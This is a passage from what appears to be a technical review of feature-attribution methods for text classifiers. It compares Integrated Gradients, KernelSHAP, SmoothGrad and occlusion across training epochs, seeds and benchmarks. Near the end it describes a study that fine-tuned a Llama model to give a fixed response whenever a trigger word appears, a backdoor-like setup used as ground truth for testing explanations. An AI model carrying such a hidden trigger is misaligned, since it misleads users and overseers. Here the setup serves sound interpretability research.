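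At five epochs, however, the scores were still improving at 100 steps, so it is unknown where they would have levelled off. If each further doubling added another 0.026, the scores would need four doublings, to 1,600 steps, to return to the one-epoch score. That assumption is optimistic, but language models can need roughly this many steps. *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) reports that the approximation error settled at around 500 steps for Falcon, Llama and Mistral models, and used 1,000 for Qwen. *XU-RS* (2026) used 512 points for most of its reference inputs and 2,048 for the rest. By contrast, in an image network studied in *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (2026), the scores summed to within 1% of the change in output with as few as eight steps.

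Overfitting does not always come with numerical error. Bartička's smaller sentiment models also overfitted, but increasing the steps from 20 to 100 added 0.003 for BERT-medium and nothing for the two smallest. Numerical error in the path integral also cannot explain why SmoothGrad × input and Chefer and colleagues' method declined, since neither computes such an integral. For Integrated Gradients, numerical error is a proven but probably minor part of the five-epoch problem.

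### Points that no sentence occupies

Bartička attributes the harm to both numerical error and a more fundamental problem. An overfitted model behaves reasonably on inputs like those in its training data, but Integrated Gradients also evaluates it on artificial inputs, where the gradient may oscillate.

Halfway between the embedding of "dull" and a vector of zeros, for example, lies a list of 768 numbers that belongs to no word. Sanyal and Ren (2021), in *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models*, measured how far such points are from real words. For a word w with m points w¹, …, wᵐ on its path, their word-approximation error is

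WAE = (1/m) · Σ (distance from wᵏ to the nearest embedding in the vocabulary)

They then bent the path to pass closer to real words, using two search rules, Greedy and MaxCount. The table shows some of their results for models fine-tuned on film reviews.

| Model and data | Path | Word-approximation error | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, short reviews | Straight | 0.302 | 0.237 |
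| | Greedy | 0.249 | 0.292 |
| | MaxCount | 0.173 | 0.272 |
| RoBERTa, IMDb | Straight | 0.708 | 0.226 |
| | Greedy | 0.484 | 0.198 |
| | MaxCount | 0.470 | 0.121 |

Sanyal and Ren report that the bent paths beat the straight one and other gradient-based methods in eight of nine combinations of model and dataset, all except RoBERTa on IMDb. Getting closer to real words usually helps, but the closest path isn't always the best. On BERT, MaxCount came closest but scored lower than Greedy. The bent paths also change which gradients the method collects, so the improvement may not come from realism alone. Because Sanyal and Ren used finished checkpoints, they could not tell whether unrealistic points do more harm as fine-tuning goes on.

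If unrealistic inputs cause the decline, methods that use inputs further from the real sentence should decline more. Integrated Gradients, which uses inputs all the way to the baseline, lost 35% of its lead over random scores between one epoch and five. SmoothGrad × input, which Bartička ran with only 5% noise, lost 26%, which fits that prediction. But Chefer and colleagues' method lost 29% even though it takes gradients only at the real sentence, so unrealistic inputs cannot be the reason for its decline.

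KernelSHAP did not decline, which is puzzling because it feeds the model sentences with many words missing. One possible reason is that, although these sentences are unnatural, every embedding in them belongs to a real token, so their word-approximation error is zero.

Another explanation is that KernelSHAP compares the model's outputs on inputs that differ by whole words, which are far apart in the input space. A small, local bump in the output slightly shifts a few of those outputs, and the linear fit averages out the shifts. But the gradient on the side of the bump can be large no matter how low the bump is.

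Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, show that the distance matters more than the use of derivatives. They compare SmoothGrad with a variant of LIME that draws the same normally distributed noise, runs the model on the noisy inputs and fits a linear function to the outputs. With enough samples, both methods give feature i the score

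cov(aᵢ, f(a)) / σ²

where a is the noisy input and σ the standard deviation of the noise. A gradient-based and a perturbation-based method thus converge on the same explanation. Agarwal and colleagues also prove that how fast this explanation can change as the input moves is at most the model's largest gradient divided by 2σ. Wider noise makes the explanation steadier, and a steeper model makes it less steady.

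SmoothGrad removes the ripple from the beginning of this section only if its noise is wide enough. With a standard deviation (σ) of 0.05, it averages the ripple away and again gives both words ½, but with a σ of 0.005, 78% of the error remains. SmoothGrad × input could therefore have declined because Bartička's overfitted models were uneven on a scale wider than the 5% noise. KernelSHAP takes far longer steps. The number of model evaluations does not explain the difference, because KernelSHAP held steady even with 100 masks, while SmoothGrad × input declined with 100 noisy copies.

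Nobody has tested which of the two reasons protects KernelSHAP. A test could use masks that move a word's embedding only halfway to the baseline. Those inputs would be as unrealistic as the points on an Integrated Gradients path, but KernelSHAP would still compare outputs over fairly long distances. If its scores stayed steady from epoch to epoch, averaging would be the better explanation.

### Sharper curvature near the real sentence

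The decline in Chefer and colleagues' method must have a cause that acts at the sentence itself. The most plausible cause is curvature, which is how fast the gradient changes as the input changes. Where curvature is high, the gradient describes the model's behaviour only very close to the input, so it poorly predicts the effect of removing a word.

*Explaining Natural Language Processing Classifiers with Occlusion and Language Modeling* (2021) points out that every possible text is surrounded by a region of embedding space that contains no other possible text. A gradient describes how the output changes under infinitely small moves within this region. The training data therefore determine the model's output at a training text but put little constraint on its gradient there.

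Lin and colleagues note that guaranteeing similar explanations for similar inputs requires a limit on how fast the output changes for removal-based methods, and on how fast the gradient changes for gradient-based methods. *Efficiently Training Low-Curvature Neural Networks* (2022) proves that a model's curvature, relative to the size of its gradient, limits how much the gradient can differ between two nearby inputs. So if overfitting raises a model's curvature much more than its steepness, it will harm gradient-based scores but not KernelSHAP's.

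There is evidence that overfitting raises curvature in image classifiers. In *Memorization Through the Lens of Curvature of Loss Function Around Samples*, Garg, Ravikumar and Roy (2023) shifted each image slightly in ten random directions and measured how much the gradient of the loss changed. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs, their network began to overfit around epoch 20 of 300. The curvature around training images rose until about then and fell afterwards, while the curvature around held-out images kept rising throughout training.

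Garg and colleagues attribute the fall to overconfidence. Once the network classifies every training image correctly, it can lower the loss further only by pushing the logits apart, and the saturated softmax then hardly responds to small changes. Training does not push the logits apart in this way on held-out images.

The rising curve may not apply to Bartička's results, even though Bartička scored the attributions on held-out sentences. In a two-class model, the first and second derivatives of the loss both contain the factor 1 − p, where p is the probability of the correct class. This factor is close to 0 for a confident correct prediction and close to 1 for a confident mistake. An average over held-out images could therefore rise mainly because of the mistakes, and Bartička left mistakes out.

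Two related studies support the link between curvature and memorization. *Unveiling Privacy, Memorization, and Input Curvature Links* compared curvature with a memorization score, which measures how much a model's prediction for an example depends on training on that example.

That 2024 study averaged results over 1,000 networks for CIFAR-100 and 100 for ImageNet, and found that curvature rose almost linearly with the score. *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) found that image generators begin to memorize at about the step where curvature on held-out images diverges from curvature on training images.

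The evidence for language models is indirect and comes from making models smoother. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) replaced the sharp-cornered functions inside image and text classifiers with smooth ones. Gradient explanations became more robust and had lower infidelity, a measure of how badly attributions predict the effect of changing the input.

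Li, He and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Faithful Explanations for Text Classification with Robustness Improvement*, added two penalties to fine-tuning, one on large loss gradients and one on outputs that change under small shifts in the embeddings. On film-review sentences, the normalised comprehensiveness score for Integrated Gradients rose from 0.26 to 0.43, while the score for random attributions rose only from 0.19 to 0.22. But the training also pushed the model's attention towards its own Integrated Gradients scores, so smoothness may explain only part of the gain.

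Curvature fits the epoch results better than the other candidates because it can account for the declines in all of Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad × input and Chefer and colleagues' method. This is still a conjecture, because none of these studies measured how a language model's curvature changed from epoch to epoch. Garg and colleagues' procedure could measure it with only about ten extra gradient computations per input, and applying the procedure to the logit difference z instead of the loss would remove the factor 1 − p. If curvature caused the decline, it should rise between the first epoch and the fifth, and rise most in the sentences where the gradient-based methods stopped identifying the right word but KernelSHAP still identified it.

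## Do two fine-tuning runs give the same explanations?

The random seed used in fine-tuning sets the initial weights of the new classification layer, the order of the training texts, and which parts of the network dropout switches off at each step to reduce overfitting. If two runs that differ only in their seed explain the same prediction differently, a change between two epochs is weak evidence that longer training matters unless it is larger than the difference between seeds. For example, suppose the one-epoch and five-epoch checkpoints of a model share 70% of their top words for a review. If two one-epoch models with different seeds also share 70%, longer training has changed the explanation no more than a new seed would.

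Average quality can stay steady across runs even when individual explanations change. In Bartička's main experiments, the top-1 overlap of Integrated Gradients varied little across five runs. But two models can each match people's top word in a different 30% of sentences. The decline over epochs can therefore be real even if seeds change individual explanations a great deal.

### Two runs compared word by word

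Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021) ran the most direct test, in *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*. They trained pairs of classifiers that differed only in the initial weights of the layers on top of the pretrained encoder, which turns text into numbers. They used four encoders (BERT, RoBERTa and a smaller version of each) and four datasets (financial headlines, film-review sentences, IMDb reviews and short biographies). The two models in each pair gave the same label to 88% to 98% of test texts.

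For texts on which a pair agreed, they compared the top-scored quarter of the tokens, A for one model and B for the other:

Jaccard similarity = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

If the two sets are the same size and share a proportion s of their tokens, their Jaccard similarity is s/(2 − s). A similarity of 68% means that about 81% of the top tokens are the same, while two randomly chosen quarters of the tokens would have a similarity of about 14%. The table gives averages over the 16 combinations of encoder and dataset. The last column compares the first model with a copy whose top layers have random weights.

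| Method | Two trained models | Trained model and copy with random top layers |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, L2 norm | 68% | 69% |
| SmoothGrad, L2 norm | 67% | 64% |
| Integrated Gradients, L2 norm | 56% | 50% |
| KernelSHAP | 65% | 29% |

KernelSHAP was no steadier between runs than the plain gradient. Integrated Gradients was the least steady, with similarities from 35% to 82%. Even with the steadier methods, the two models' explanations can differ greatly on a single text. For one positive sentence about a "suspense yarn", the gradient's top six tokens in the two models had only "at" and "yarn" in common, a similarity of 20%. For another sentence, the two sets were identical.

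These figures may understate the effect of a new seed, because Zafar and colleagues fine-tuned at most the last two layers of each encoder and left the rest unchanged. However, Wu and Ong (2021), in *On Explaining Your Explanations of BERT*, found fairly close agreement when they fine-tuned BERT twice on each of four sentiment datasets. For both gradient and gradient × input, the scores from the two runs had a correlation of 0.91 on short film reviews and 0.81 to 0.82 on IMDb reviews. A method that traces attention weights had lower correlations on every dataset, from 0.73 to 0.85. Wu and Ong did not test any perturbation-based methods.

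*Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà, 2022) compares explanations across ten BERT models fine-tuned on film-review sentences. The paper's method, ALTI, which tracks each token's contribution through the attention layers, gave more similar explanations across the ten models than gradient-based methods did. The models also had different pretraining seeds, so their differences were not due to fine-tuning alone. ALTI also ignores the classification layer and gives the same explanation for every class, which removes one source of variation but leaves out part of the model.

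### A model with random top layers

The results in the last column of the table are less damaging to gradients than they look. If an explanation hardly changes when random weights replace trained ones, it can't carry much information about what the model learned. The plain gradient fails by that standard, since its explanations for a trained model resembled those for the model's randomised copy as closely as those for another trained model.

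However, the copy kept the first model's whole encoder. By the chain rule, the gradient for token i is

∂f/∂xᵢ = Jᵢᵀv

where Jᵢ holds the derivatives of the encoder's output with respect to the token's embedding, and v holds the derivatives of f with respect to the encoder's output. New top layers change v but leave every Jᵢ as it was. A token that strongly affects the encoder's output will tend to have a large gradient norm whatever v is. A norm also hides signs. If the new layers make a word count against a class instead of for it, with equal strength, its gradient norm stays the same but its Shapley value changes sign. KernelSHAP's large drop may owe something to this. Bartička used signed scores, so the failure of the norm does not carry over directly to the thesis.

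Zafar and colleagues also count it as a failure that explanations of the randomised model beat random scores in a deletion test. For BERT on film-review sentences, changing the randomised model's prediction required deleting 26% of the tokens when they were ranked by KernelSHAP, compared with 49% when they were ranked by random scores. But a network with random top layers still computes its output from the words, so a faithful method should find the words that affect that output. The result does show that a good deletion score is no evidence that the model has learned anything sensible. Passing the randomisation test doesn't prove that a method is good either. *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a 2026 taxonomy of attribution methods, calls such checks necessary but not sufficient.

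### How the final layer was trained

In image models, how the final layer is trained can greatly affect explanations. In *How to Probe*, Gairola, Böhle and colleagues (2025) froze pretrained networks and trained only a new classification layer, once with cross-entropy loss and once with binary cross-entropy, which treats each class as a separate yes/no question. They then explained each class in a grid of images and measured how much of the positive attribution fell on the correct image. For relevance propagation on a DINO-pretrained network, binary cross-entropy raised this share from 52% to 92%. It also improved results for LIME and Integrated Gradients, and for Chefer and colleagues' method it raised the share by 4 to 16 points on three vision transformers. Gradient × input improved consistently only on a type of network designed to be interpretable.

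They suspect a property of the softmax function. Adding the same amount to every class's logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Take two words a and b, with logits

z₁ = 3a + b and z₂ = 0

and add 4b to both:

z₁ = 3a + 5b and z₂ = 4b

The two models always give the same probabilities, but when both words are present, gradient × input on z₁ gives them scores of 3 and 1 for the first model and 3 and 5 for the second. Gairola and colleagues built two such layers for an image classifier. With one, 65.7% of the positive attribution fell on the right picture, and with the other, 11.9% did.

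The same algebra applies to a language model and suggests one way seeds could matter. Under cross-entropy, the gradient for the final-layer weights of class k is (pₖ − tₖ)h, where h is the layer's input, pₖ is the predicted probability, and tₖ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. These gradients sum to zero over the classes, so plain gradient descent leaves the sum of the class weights at its random starting value unless something else, such as weight decay, shrinks it. Two runs with different seeds can therefore end with different random shifts in the logits.

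A simple remedy is to explain z₁ − z₂ or the probabilities, since the shift cancels in both. Bartička explained probabilities, so this problem can't have affected those results. This work did not test whether the choice of loss matters as much for text as for images.

### Where the evidence sits in the text

Agreement between seeds also depends on the task. In *Explanation sensitivity to the randomness of large language models*, Bogaert, de Marneffe and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned CamemBERT, a French variant of BERT, 200 times to tell news articles from opinion pieces. They used a version of Chefer and colleagues' method to explain the models' predictions on two short news texts. Explanations from different runs had a correlation of 0.15 for one text and 0.39 for the other, far below the figures for sentiment. Keeping only the 50 most accurate models raised the correlations only slightly,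 to 0.18 and 0.47.

Models fine-tuned with three different seeds all classified another article correctly, but their explanations differed. Two of the models put most weight on punctuation, conjunctions and quotation marks, while the third put it on nouns such as "parties", "government" and "European Union". A reader who saw only the third explanation would probably find it convincing and get quite a different idea of how such models recognise news.

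Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026), in *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*, used simpler tasks to test when seeds matter. In one, a ten-word sentence belonged to the first class if it contained "John" and to the second if it contained "James". They selected 100 of 200 models, all perfectly accurate, and found that the explanations agreed almost perfectly, with the name getting nearly all the relevance. They then replaced "James" with random words, so that only the absence of "John" marked the second class. For that class, the correlation between a single explanation and the average of the others fell to about 0.7, which corresponds to roughly 0.5 between two single runs. No word in those sentences identifies the class, so the method has no particular word to highlight.

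The same happened with real texts. Explanations varied less between runs when models separated astrophysics abstracts from mathematics abstracts, which have distinctive vocabularies, than when they separated news from opinion. Film reviews probably fall in between, because they contain clear sentiment words but often several that would each be enough to classify the review.

None of these text studies separates the effects of initial weights, data order and dropout. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, did so for small networks, training 100 models for each source of randomness. On tabular data, different initial weights generally reduced agreement between explanations most, while on images the effects of the three sources differed less. Initial weights may matter less in fine-tuning, where only the top layers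 start from scratch, than in these networks, where every layer did.

### Sentences instead of words

Scoring whole sentences instead of individual words often gives more stable explanations. *More Than Words* (Zafar, Schmidt and colleagues, 2021) repeated the two tests on IMDb reviews, medical abstracts and Wikipedia articles with the same four encoders. KernelSHAP can remove whole sentences, and Integrated Gradients can score a sentence by summing the scores of its words.

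With KernelSHAP, the top quarter of sentences agreed better between two initialisations than the top quarter of tokens for all reviews and abstracts, by a median of 5 to 22 points. For every encoder, tokens agreed better than sentences on Wikipedia articles. A review has about 10 sentences and an article 117, so the advantage of sentences on shorter texts may come mostly from having fewer items to rank. With Integrated Gradients, sentences also tended to agree better than tokens on reviews and abstracts. But in 10 of 12 cases, its sentence scores resembled those of the randomised model more than its token scores did, so some of that agreement may have little to do with what the model learned.

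KernelSHAP also has less sampling error when there are fewer items to score. Ten sentences allow only 1,024 combinations, about half the number of masks used in the study. When Zafar, Schmidt and colleagues explained the same reviews ten times with the same BERT model, the overlap between repeats was a median of 62 percentage points higher for sentences than for tokens. Since overlap cannot exceed 100%, the token overlap was at most 38% for at least half the reviews.

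That is hard to reconcile with the 68% agreement that the earlier study reports for KernelSHAP between two different BERT models on IMDb. Explanations of two different models should not agree more than repeated explanations of the same model. Both models may have received the same random masks and therefore shared sampling errors. If so, part of KernelSHAP's apparent consistency between fine-tuning runs comes from the masks.

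Sentence scores also can't show which word mattered. Highlighting sentences didn't help annotators label IMDb reviews more accurately, either. They were right 87% of the time without highlights, 84% with highlighted sentences and 80% with highlighted words.

### Can two different explanations both be right?

Gradients, Integrated Gradients and exact Shapley values would score words identically for any two models that gave the same output on every possible input, including embeddings that belong to no word. Sundararajan and colleagues call this property implementation invariance. Zafar and colleagues present their comparison of two initialisations as a test of it, but their models did not meet that condition. For example, the two BERT models for film-review sentences agreed on 94% of test labels, which is a much weaker match than giving the same output on every input. If two models have different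 exact gradients, they compute different functions, and each set of scores may be correct for its own model.

If either of two words of praise is enough to classify a text as positive, the model from one run might rely on the first word and the model from another run on the second. Their explanations would then differ, and both would be faithful. But explanations can also differ because of a trivial difference between the models' functions, such as a small ripple that changes the gradients drastically but barely changes the outputs.

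Testing each run's explanation on both models would help to distinguish these cases. One could replace the words that run A's explanation ranks highest, measure how far the outputs of A and B fall, and then do the same with B's explanation. If each explanation predicts its own model's behaviour better than the other's, the runs rely on different words. If both explanations work equally well on both models, their disagreement reveals little about how the models use the text. KernelSHAP would first need enough masks to make its sampling error small.

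How much the disagreement matters depends on the question. Other seeds are irrelevant when explaining why a deployed model rejected an application, but a claim about which words distinguish opinion from news needs to hold across runs. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) explains why one run isn't enough for such a claim, since even a perfectly faithful explanation describes one arbitrary member of a set of equally good models. Bogaert and colleagues raise a harder case, in which an automated court could give a defendant many different explanations of the same judgment. Each might be faithful to one model, but the choice between them would be partly arbitrary.

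### Larger models

The seed comparisons for text described here all use models close to BERT in size. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025), a study of cognitive biases in language models, notes that large models are rarely compared across several seeds because fine-tuning them is expensive. It uses three seeds, but to measure biases in the models' answers rather than explanations. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) finds that seeds change both overall scores and predictions on individual test items in standard language benchmarks. When a prediction changes, we should not expect its explanation to stay the same. It remains an open question how much explanations vary across seeds when a model with billions of parameters makes the same prediction.

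## Are perturbation-based methods more reliable overall?

So far, the main evidence for perturbation-based methods comes from KernelSHAP, which was stable across epochs on short film reviews. On longer texts, and in some other tests, KernelSHAP does little better than the plain gradient or even random scores. Neither perturbation-based nor gradient-based methods are more reliable in every test, and methods of the same type often differ more from each other than the two types do.

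### Four sentiment models

Bartička's main experiments compare seven models, each trained five times, with the length of training fixed for each model. Four are BERT models of different sizes that classify film reviews, and three classify Czech news articles. For the reviews, the table shows top-1 overlap with human word ratings. KernelSHAP used 500 masks, SmoothGrad × input 100 noisy copies, and Integrated Gradients 100 steps.

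| Model (parameters) | KernelSHAP | SmoothGrad × input | Integrated Gradients | Gradient | Random scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base (110 million) | 0.403 | 0.362 | 0.290 | 0.145 | 0.057 |
| BERT-medium (42 million) | 0.407 | 0.422 | 0.387 | 0.171 | 0.066 |
| BERT-small (29 million) | 0.394 | 0.439 | 0.380 | 0.166 | 0.060 |
| BERT-mini (11 million) | 0.423 | 0.436 | 0.414 | 0.164 | 0.063 |

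KernelSHAP is clearly ahead on BERT-base, where its lead over SmoothGrad × input is about four times the standard deviation between runs. SmoothGrad × input is ahead on BERT-medium and BERT-small, and the two are too close to rank on BERT-mini. KernelSHAP's score barely changes across models, while the score for Integrated Gradients rises from 0.290 on the largest model to 0.414 on the smallest. So KernelSHAP leads on BERT-base mostly because the gradient-based methods do badly there. Overfitting probably explains part of their poor scores, since SmoothGrad × input matched KernelSHAP after one epoch of training instead of three.

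KernelSHAP's lead also depends on the computing budget. With 100 masks, it scores 0.327 on BERT-base, about the same as SmoothGrad × input with 20 noisy copies (0.330). On the three smaller models, KernelSHAP with 100 masks scores lower than Integrated Gradients with only 20 steps.

Which method does better depends even on how many words are compared. On BERT-medium, SmoothGrad × input is better at finding the single most important word, but KernelSHAP overlaps more with people's top five (0.498 against 0.485). KernelSHAP's results also depend on the token it substitutes for missing words. On BERT-base with 200 masks, padding tokens give a better top-1 overlap than BERT's "unknown word" token (0.373 against 0.337) but a worse top-5 overlap (0.448 against 0.475). On BERT-medium, padding is the worst of the three substitutes for finding the top word.

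Bartička chose the substitute token, noise level and baseline input based on their scores on the same test sentences used in the final comparison. This probably inflates the results slightly for methods with such settings, but not for the plain gradient, which has nothing to adjust.

### Longer texts need more masks

The Czech news articles average 292 tokens, compared with 24 for the reviews. KernelSHAP is among the weakest methods on these articles. The scores below are the share of an article's keywords that appear among the five highest-ranked words.

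| Model | KernelSHAP, 100 masks | 200 masks | 500 masks | Gradient | SmoothGrad × input, 100 copies | Random scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Czert | 0.117 | 0.119 | 0.162 | 0.169 | 0.276 | 0.057 |
| Small Czech model | 0.105 | 0.110 | 0.155 | 0.164 | 0.220 | 0.054 |
| Multilingual model | 0.153 | 0.152 | 0.190 | 0.191 | 0.293 | 0.104 |

With 500 masks, KernelSHAP only just reaches the level of the much cheaper plain gradient.

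KernelSHAP has to estimate one coefficient per token, which serves as that token's score. Its fitted function must match the model on the empty and the full text, which fixes the constant term and the sum of the coefficients. That leaves M − 1 free unknowns for a text of M tokens. Each mask supplies one equation, so KernelSHAP needs at least M − 1 masks to determine the scores. For example, a model might output 1 for "a dull film" when "dull" is present and 0 otherwise. The three scores must then sum to 1. A mask that removes only "a" leaves the output at 1, so "dull" and "film" together must score 1 and "a" must score 0. These equations hold whether "dull" gets all of the credit, half of it or none. A second mask that removes one of those two words and keeps the other would determine their scores.

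A 24-token review has 23 free unknowns, so 500 masks provide about 22 equations for each. A 292-token article has 291. Bartička ran one of the small Czech models with up to 2,000 masks to see whether this was the problem:

| Masks | Equations per unknown at 292 tokens | Share of keywords found |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.3 | 0.106 |
| 200 | 0.7 | 0.111 |
| 500 | 1.7 | 0.155 |
| 1,000 | 3.4 | 0.189 |
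| 2,000 | 6.9 | 0.217 |

Going from 100 to 200 masks hardly helps, because there are still fewer equations than unknowns. The score jumps at 500 masks, when equations first outnumber unknowns, and all three Czech models show the same pattern. Having more equations than unknowns helps because a real model isn't linear, so the equations are slightly inconsistent and the fit has to average over them.

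With 2,000 masks, KernelSHAP matched SmoothGrad × input, and it was still improving when Bartička stopped for lack of time. It would need about 6,300 masks to have as many equations per unknown as it had on the short reviews. Integrated Gradients scored 0.286 with 20 steps on the same type of model.

The two datasets differ in more than length. The sentiment models overfitted and the Czech ones did not, which should favour the gradient-based methods on the news articles. Keywords are also a different standard from word ratings. But neither difference can explain why KernelSHAP's score doubled on the same model and the same articles when it used more masks.

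### Rewriting words until the prediction flips

Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh get a very different ranking of attribution methods with a test that uses no human labels. Each method ranks the words of a text, and a second language model, the editor, rewrites the top-ranked words to try to change the prediction. A method scores well if the editor can change the prediction by rewriting only a few words.

They train the editor by hiding 5% to 50% of the tokens in a text and giving it the remaining tokens, the correct label and then the full text. It learns to fill the gaps in a way that suits the label. In the test, they hide the top 10% of tokens and give the editor the label that the model under study ranked second. If the prediction does not flip, they hide another 10%, up to 50%. A text whose prediction never flips counts as 50%.

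The study uses Gemma-2b, a two-billion-parameter decoder-only model, in a version fine-tuned for each task and an instruction-tuned version. The table gives results on 200 film-review sentences, with the smallest of three editors.

| Method | Fine-tuned: tokens masked (lower is better) | Fine-tuned: predictions flipped | Instruction-tuned: tokens masked | Instruction-tuned: predictions flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
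| Gradient, L1 norm | 33.5% | 67.5% | 41.4% | 34.5% |
| Gradient, L2 norm | 33.4% | 66.5% | 41.5% | 34.0% |
| Occlusion | 35.5% | 56.5% | 40.8% | 29.5% |
| Gradient × input | 40.5% | 32.0% | 42.9% | 27.0% |
| KernelSHAP | 44.1% | 22.0% | 43.6% | 28.0% |
| Random scores | 44.6% | 22.5% | 44.8% | 21.0% |
| Integrated Gradients | 45.7% | 18.5% | 44.7% | 23.5% |

On the fine-tuned model, one gradient-based method and one perturbation-based method perform best, while another of each type does no better than chance. Results are similar with the other two editors and on longer reviews from IMDb. On news articles with four possible topics, no method clearly beats random scores.

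The flip rates are easier to interpret than the masking percentages. Among the texts that flipped, the average share of tokens masked is between 20% and 27% for every method on the fine-tuned model. The methods therefore differ mainly in how often the editor flips a text, and much less in how many tokens it masks to do so. With 200 texts, a flip rate near 22% has a standard error of about three points, which makes the results too uncertain to rank the bottom three methods.

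The gaps shrink on the instruction-tuned model because the attribution methods have become worse at picking the words that matter. The model's predictions are no harder to change, since rewriting random words flips about as many as before.

Perturbation-based methods have another problem on such a model. As with the masked news articles described earlier, Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh counted how many film-review sentences became out-of-distribution when they altered the top-ranked words. The ranges cover the attribution methods and, for rewriting, all three editors.

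| How the words were altered | Fine-tuned model | Instruction-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Rewritten by an editor | 0.4–2.4% | 0.7–10.9% |
| Deleted | 0.3–2.3% | 19.9–83.8% |
| Replaced with a mask token | 0–0.5% | 93.3–99.5% |
| Replaced with an "unknown word" token | 0.6–3.4% | 97.3–100% |
| Hidden from the attention mechanism | 0–0.1% | 62.6–80.9% |

Occlusion and KernelSHAP calculate their scores from altered versions of the input text. Most of these versions would be unlike anything the instruction-tuned model normally processes.

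The low figures for the fine-tuned model are less reassuring than they look. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh cite earlier work in which fine-tuning made models worse at detecting unusual text, and a model that fails to detect such text may still classify it erratically. More reassuringly, when they replaced the editor with simple deletion or masking, the ranking of attribution methods stayed much the same on the fine-tuned model. On the instruction-tuned model, only the three editors produced similar rankings.

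### Why the two rankings conflict

Bartička's comparison and the rewriting test share only three methods: KernelSHAP, Integrated Gradients and gradient × input. In Bartička's comparison, they ranked in that order on BERT-base, with gradient × input far behind. In the rewriting test on the fine-tuned model, gradient × input did best of the three, and the other two performed at chance level. Bartička did not test the gradient norm or occlusion, the two leading methods in the rewriting test, and Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh did not test SmoothGrad × input.

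Some of the conflict between studies comes from their settings. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh ran Integrated Gradients with five steps. Bartička used up to 100, and the score on an overfitted BERT-base was still rising. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh also do not report how many masks they used for KernelSHAP, so its poor result could come from a small sample.

The plain gradient did well in Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh's study and badly in Bartička's, probably in part because Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh took a norm of the derivatives and Bartička took their signed mean. The signed mean had also done much worse than a norm on Bastings and colleagues' planted shortcuts.

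The criterion also matters. When the editor changes "a dull film" to "a delightful film", it moves one embedding a long way in a direction that changes the prediction. A gradient norm measures how fast the output can change in any direction, which is close to the information needed for such an edit. KernelSHAP and Integrated Gradients instead measure what a word adds compared with its absence. However, occlusion also measures the effect of absence, and it did nearly as well as the gradient norm, so the criterion can't fully explain the results.

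Another possible cause is a detail of the calculation. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh explain why the model preferred one label over another, which requires subtracting the scores for the second label from the scores for the first. For KernelSHAP and Integrated Gradients, they divided each set of scores by its own L2 norm before subtracting. Suppose the words "slow" and "dull" contribute 6 and 8 to the label "negative", and 0 and 1 to "positive". Plain subtraction gives 6 and 7, so "dull" ranks first. The norms are 10 and 1, so the normalised scores are

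slow: 6/10 − 0/1 = 0.6

dull: 8/10 − 1/1 = −0.2

Now "slow" ranks first, and "dull" appears to count against the negative classification. The division gives a tiny influence on the second label as much weight as a large influence on the first. Only the two methods normalised this way did no better than chance. Rerunning them on the difference between the two labels' outputs, which needs no normalisation, would show whether the division caused their poor results.

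The agreement with human ratings that Bartička measures and the editor's success at flipping predictions could also differ even when every method works properly. People rate words that express an opinion as important, while the editor can succeed by changing any word that affects the model's prediction, even if it does so for a bad reason.

### A trigger word in a language model

Training a model to respond to a trigger word establishes which word an attribution method should identify. In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to give one fixed response whenever a particular word appeared in the prompt, and to answer normally otherwise. They made two versions, one of which responds to the trigger more reliably but does worse on other tasks. They scored each method by the share of attribution it placed on the trigger word, so a perfect score is 1.

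| Method | More reliable version | Other version |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 1.000 | 0.078 |
| Shapley value sampling | 0.669 | 0.057 |
| LIME | 0.367 | 0.018 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.135 | 0.013 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.040 | −0.006 |

All four perturbation-based methods beat Integrated Gradients, the only gradient-based method in this test. But the gap between occlusion and KernelSHAP, both perturbation-based, is about nine times the gap between KernelSHAP and Integrated Gradients. On the other version, the methods rank in the same order, but every score is close to zero and varies a lot between prompts.

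This task is ideal for occlusion because one word is both necessary and sufficient for the response. If the prompt contained two trigger words, either of which could produce the response alone, occlusion would give both a score of zero.

The gap between KernelSHAP and Shapley value sampling is more informative because both methods estimate the same quantity. Shapley value sampling adds tokens in random orders and averages the change in output that each token causes. Lee and colleagues attribute KernelSHAP's weakness to its using a linear function to approximate a nonlinear model. That can't be the full explanation, since KernelSHAP's regression gives exact Shapley values for any model if it includes every mask. Sampling error is a more likely cause. Shapley value sampling took roughly ten times as long to run as the other methods, so Lee and colleagues ran it on only 100 prompts instead of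 1,000.

The same gap appears in their tests on small networks with hand-set weights, where they knew the correct scores. On a network that computes the logical AND of its inputs, the mean squared error was 0.010 for Shapley value sampling and 0.355 for KernelSHAP. Integrated Gradients made no measurable error. On networks in which some inputs cancel the effect of others, the error was 0.055 for Shapley value sampling, 0.175 for Integrated Gradients and 0.470 for KernelSHAP.

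Lee and colleagues also measured how far attribution scores for trained networks could shift after a slight change to the input, on a task designed to make gradients change abruptly. The largest shift was 97 for gradient × input and 18 for Integrated Gradients. Among the perturbation-based methods, it was 1 for Shapley value sampling, 5 for KernelSHAP and 55 for LIME with ordinary linear regression. A perturbation-based method can therefore be less stable than a gradient-based one, even on a task that should favour perturbation-based methods.

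### Other tests on current language models

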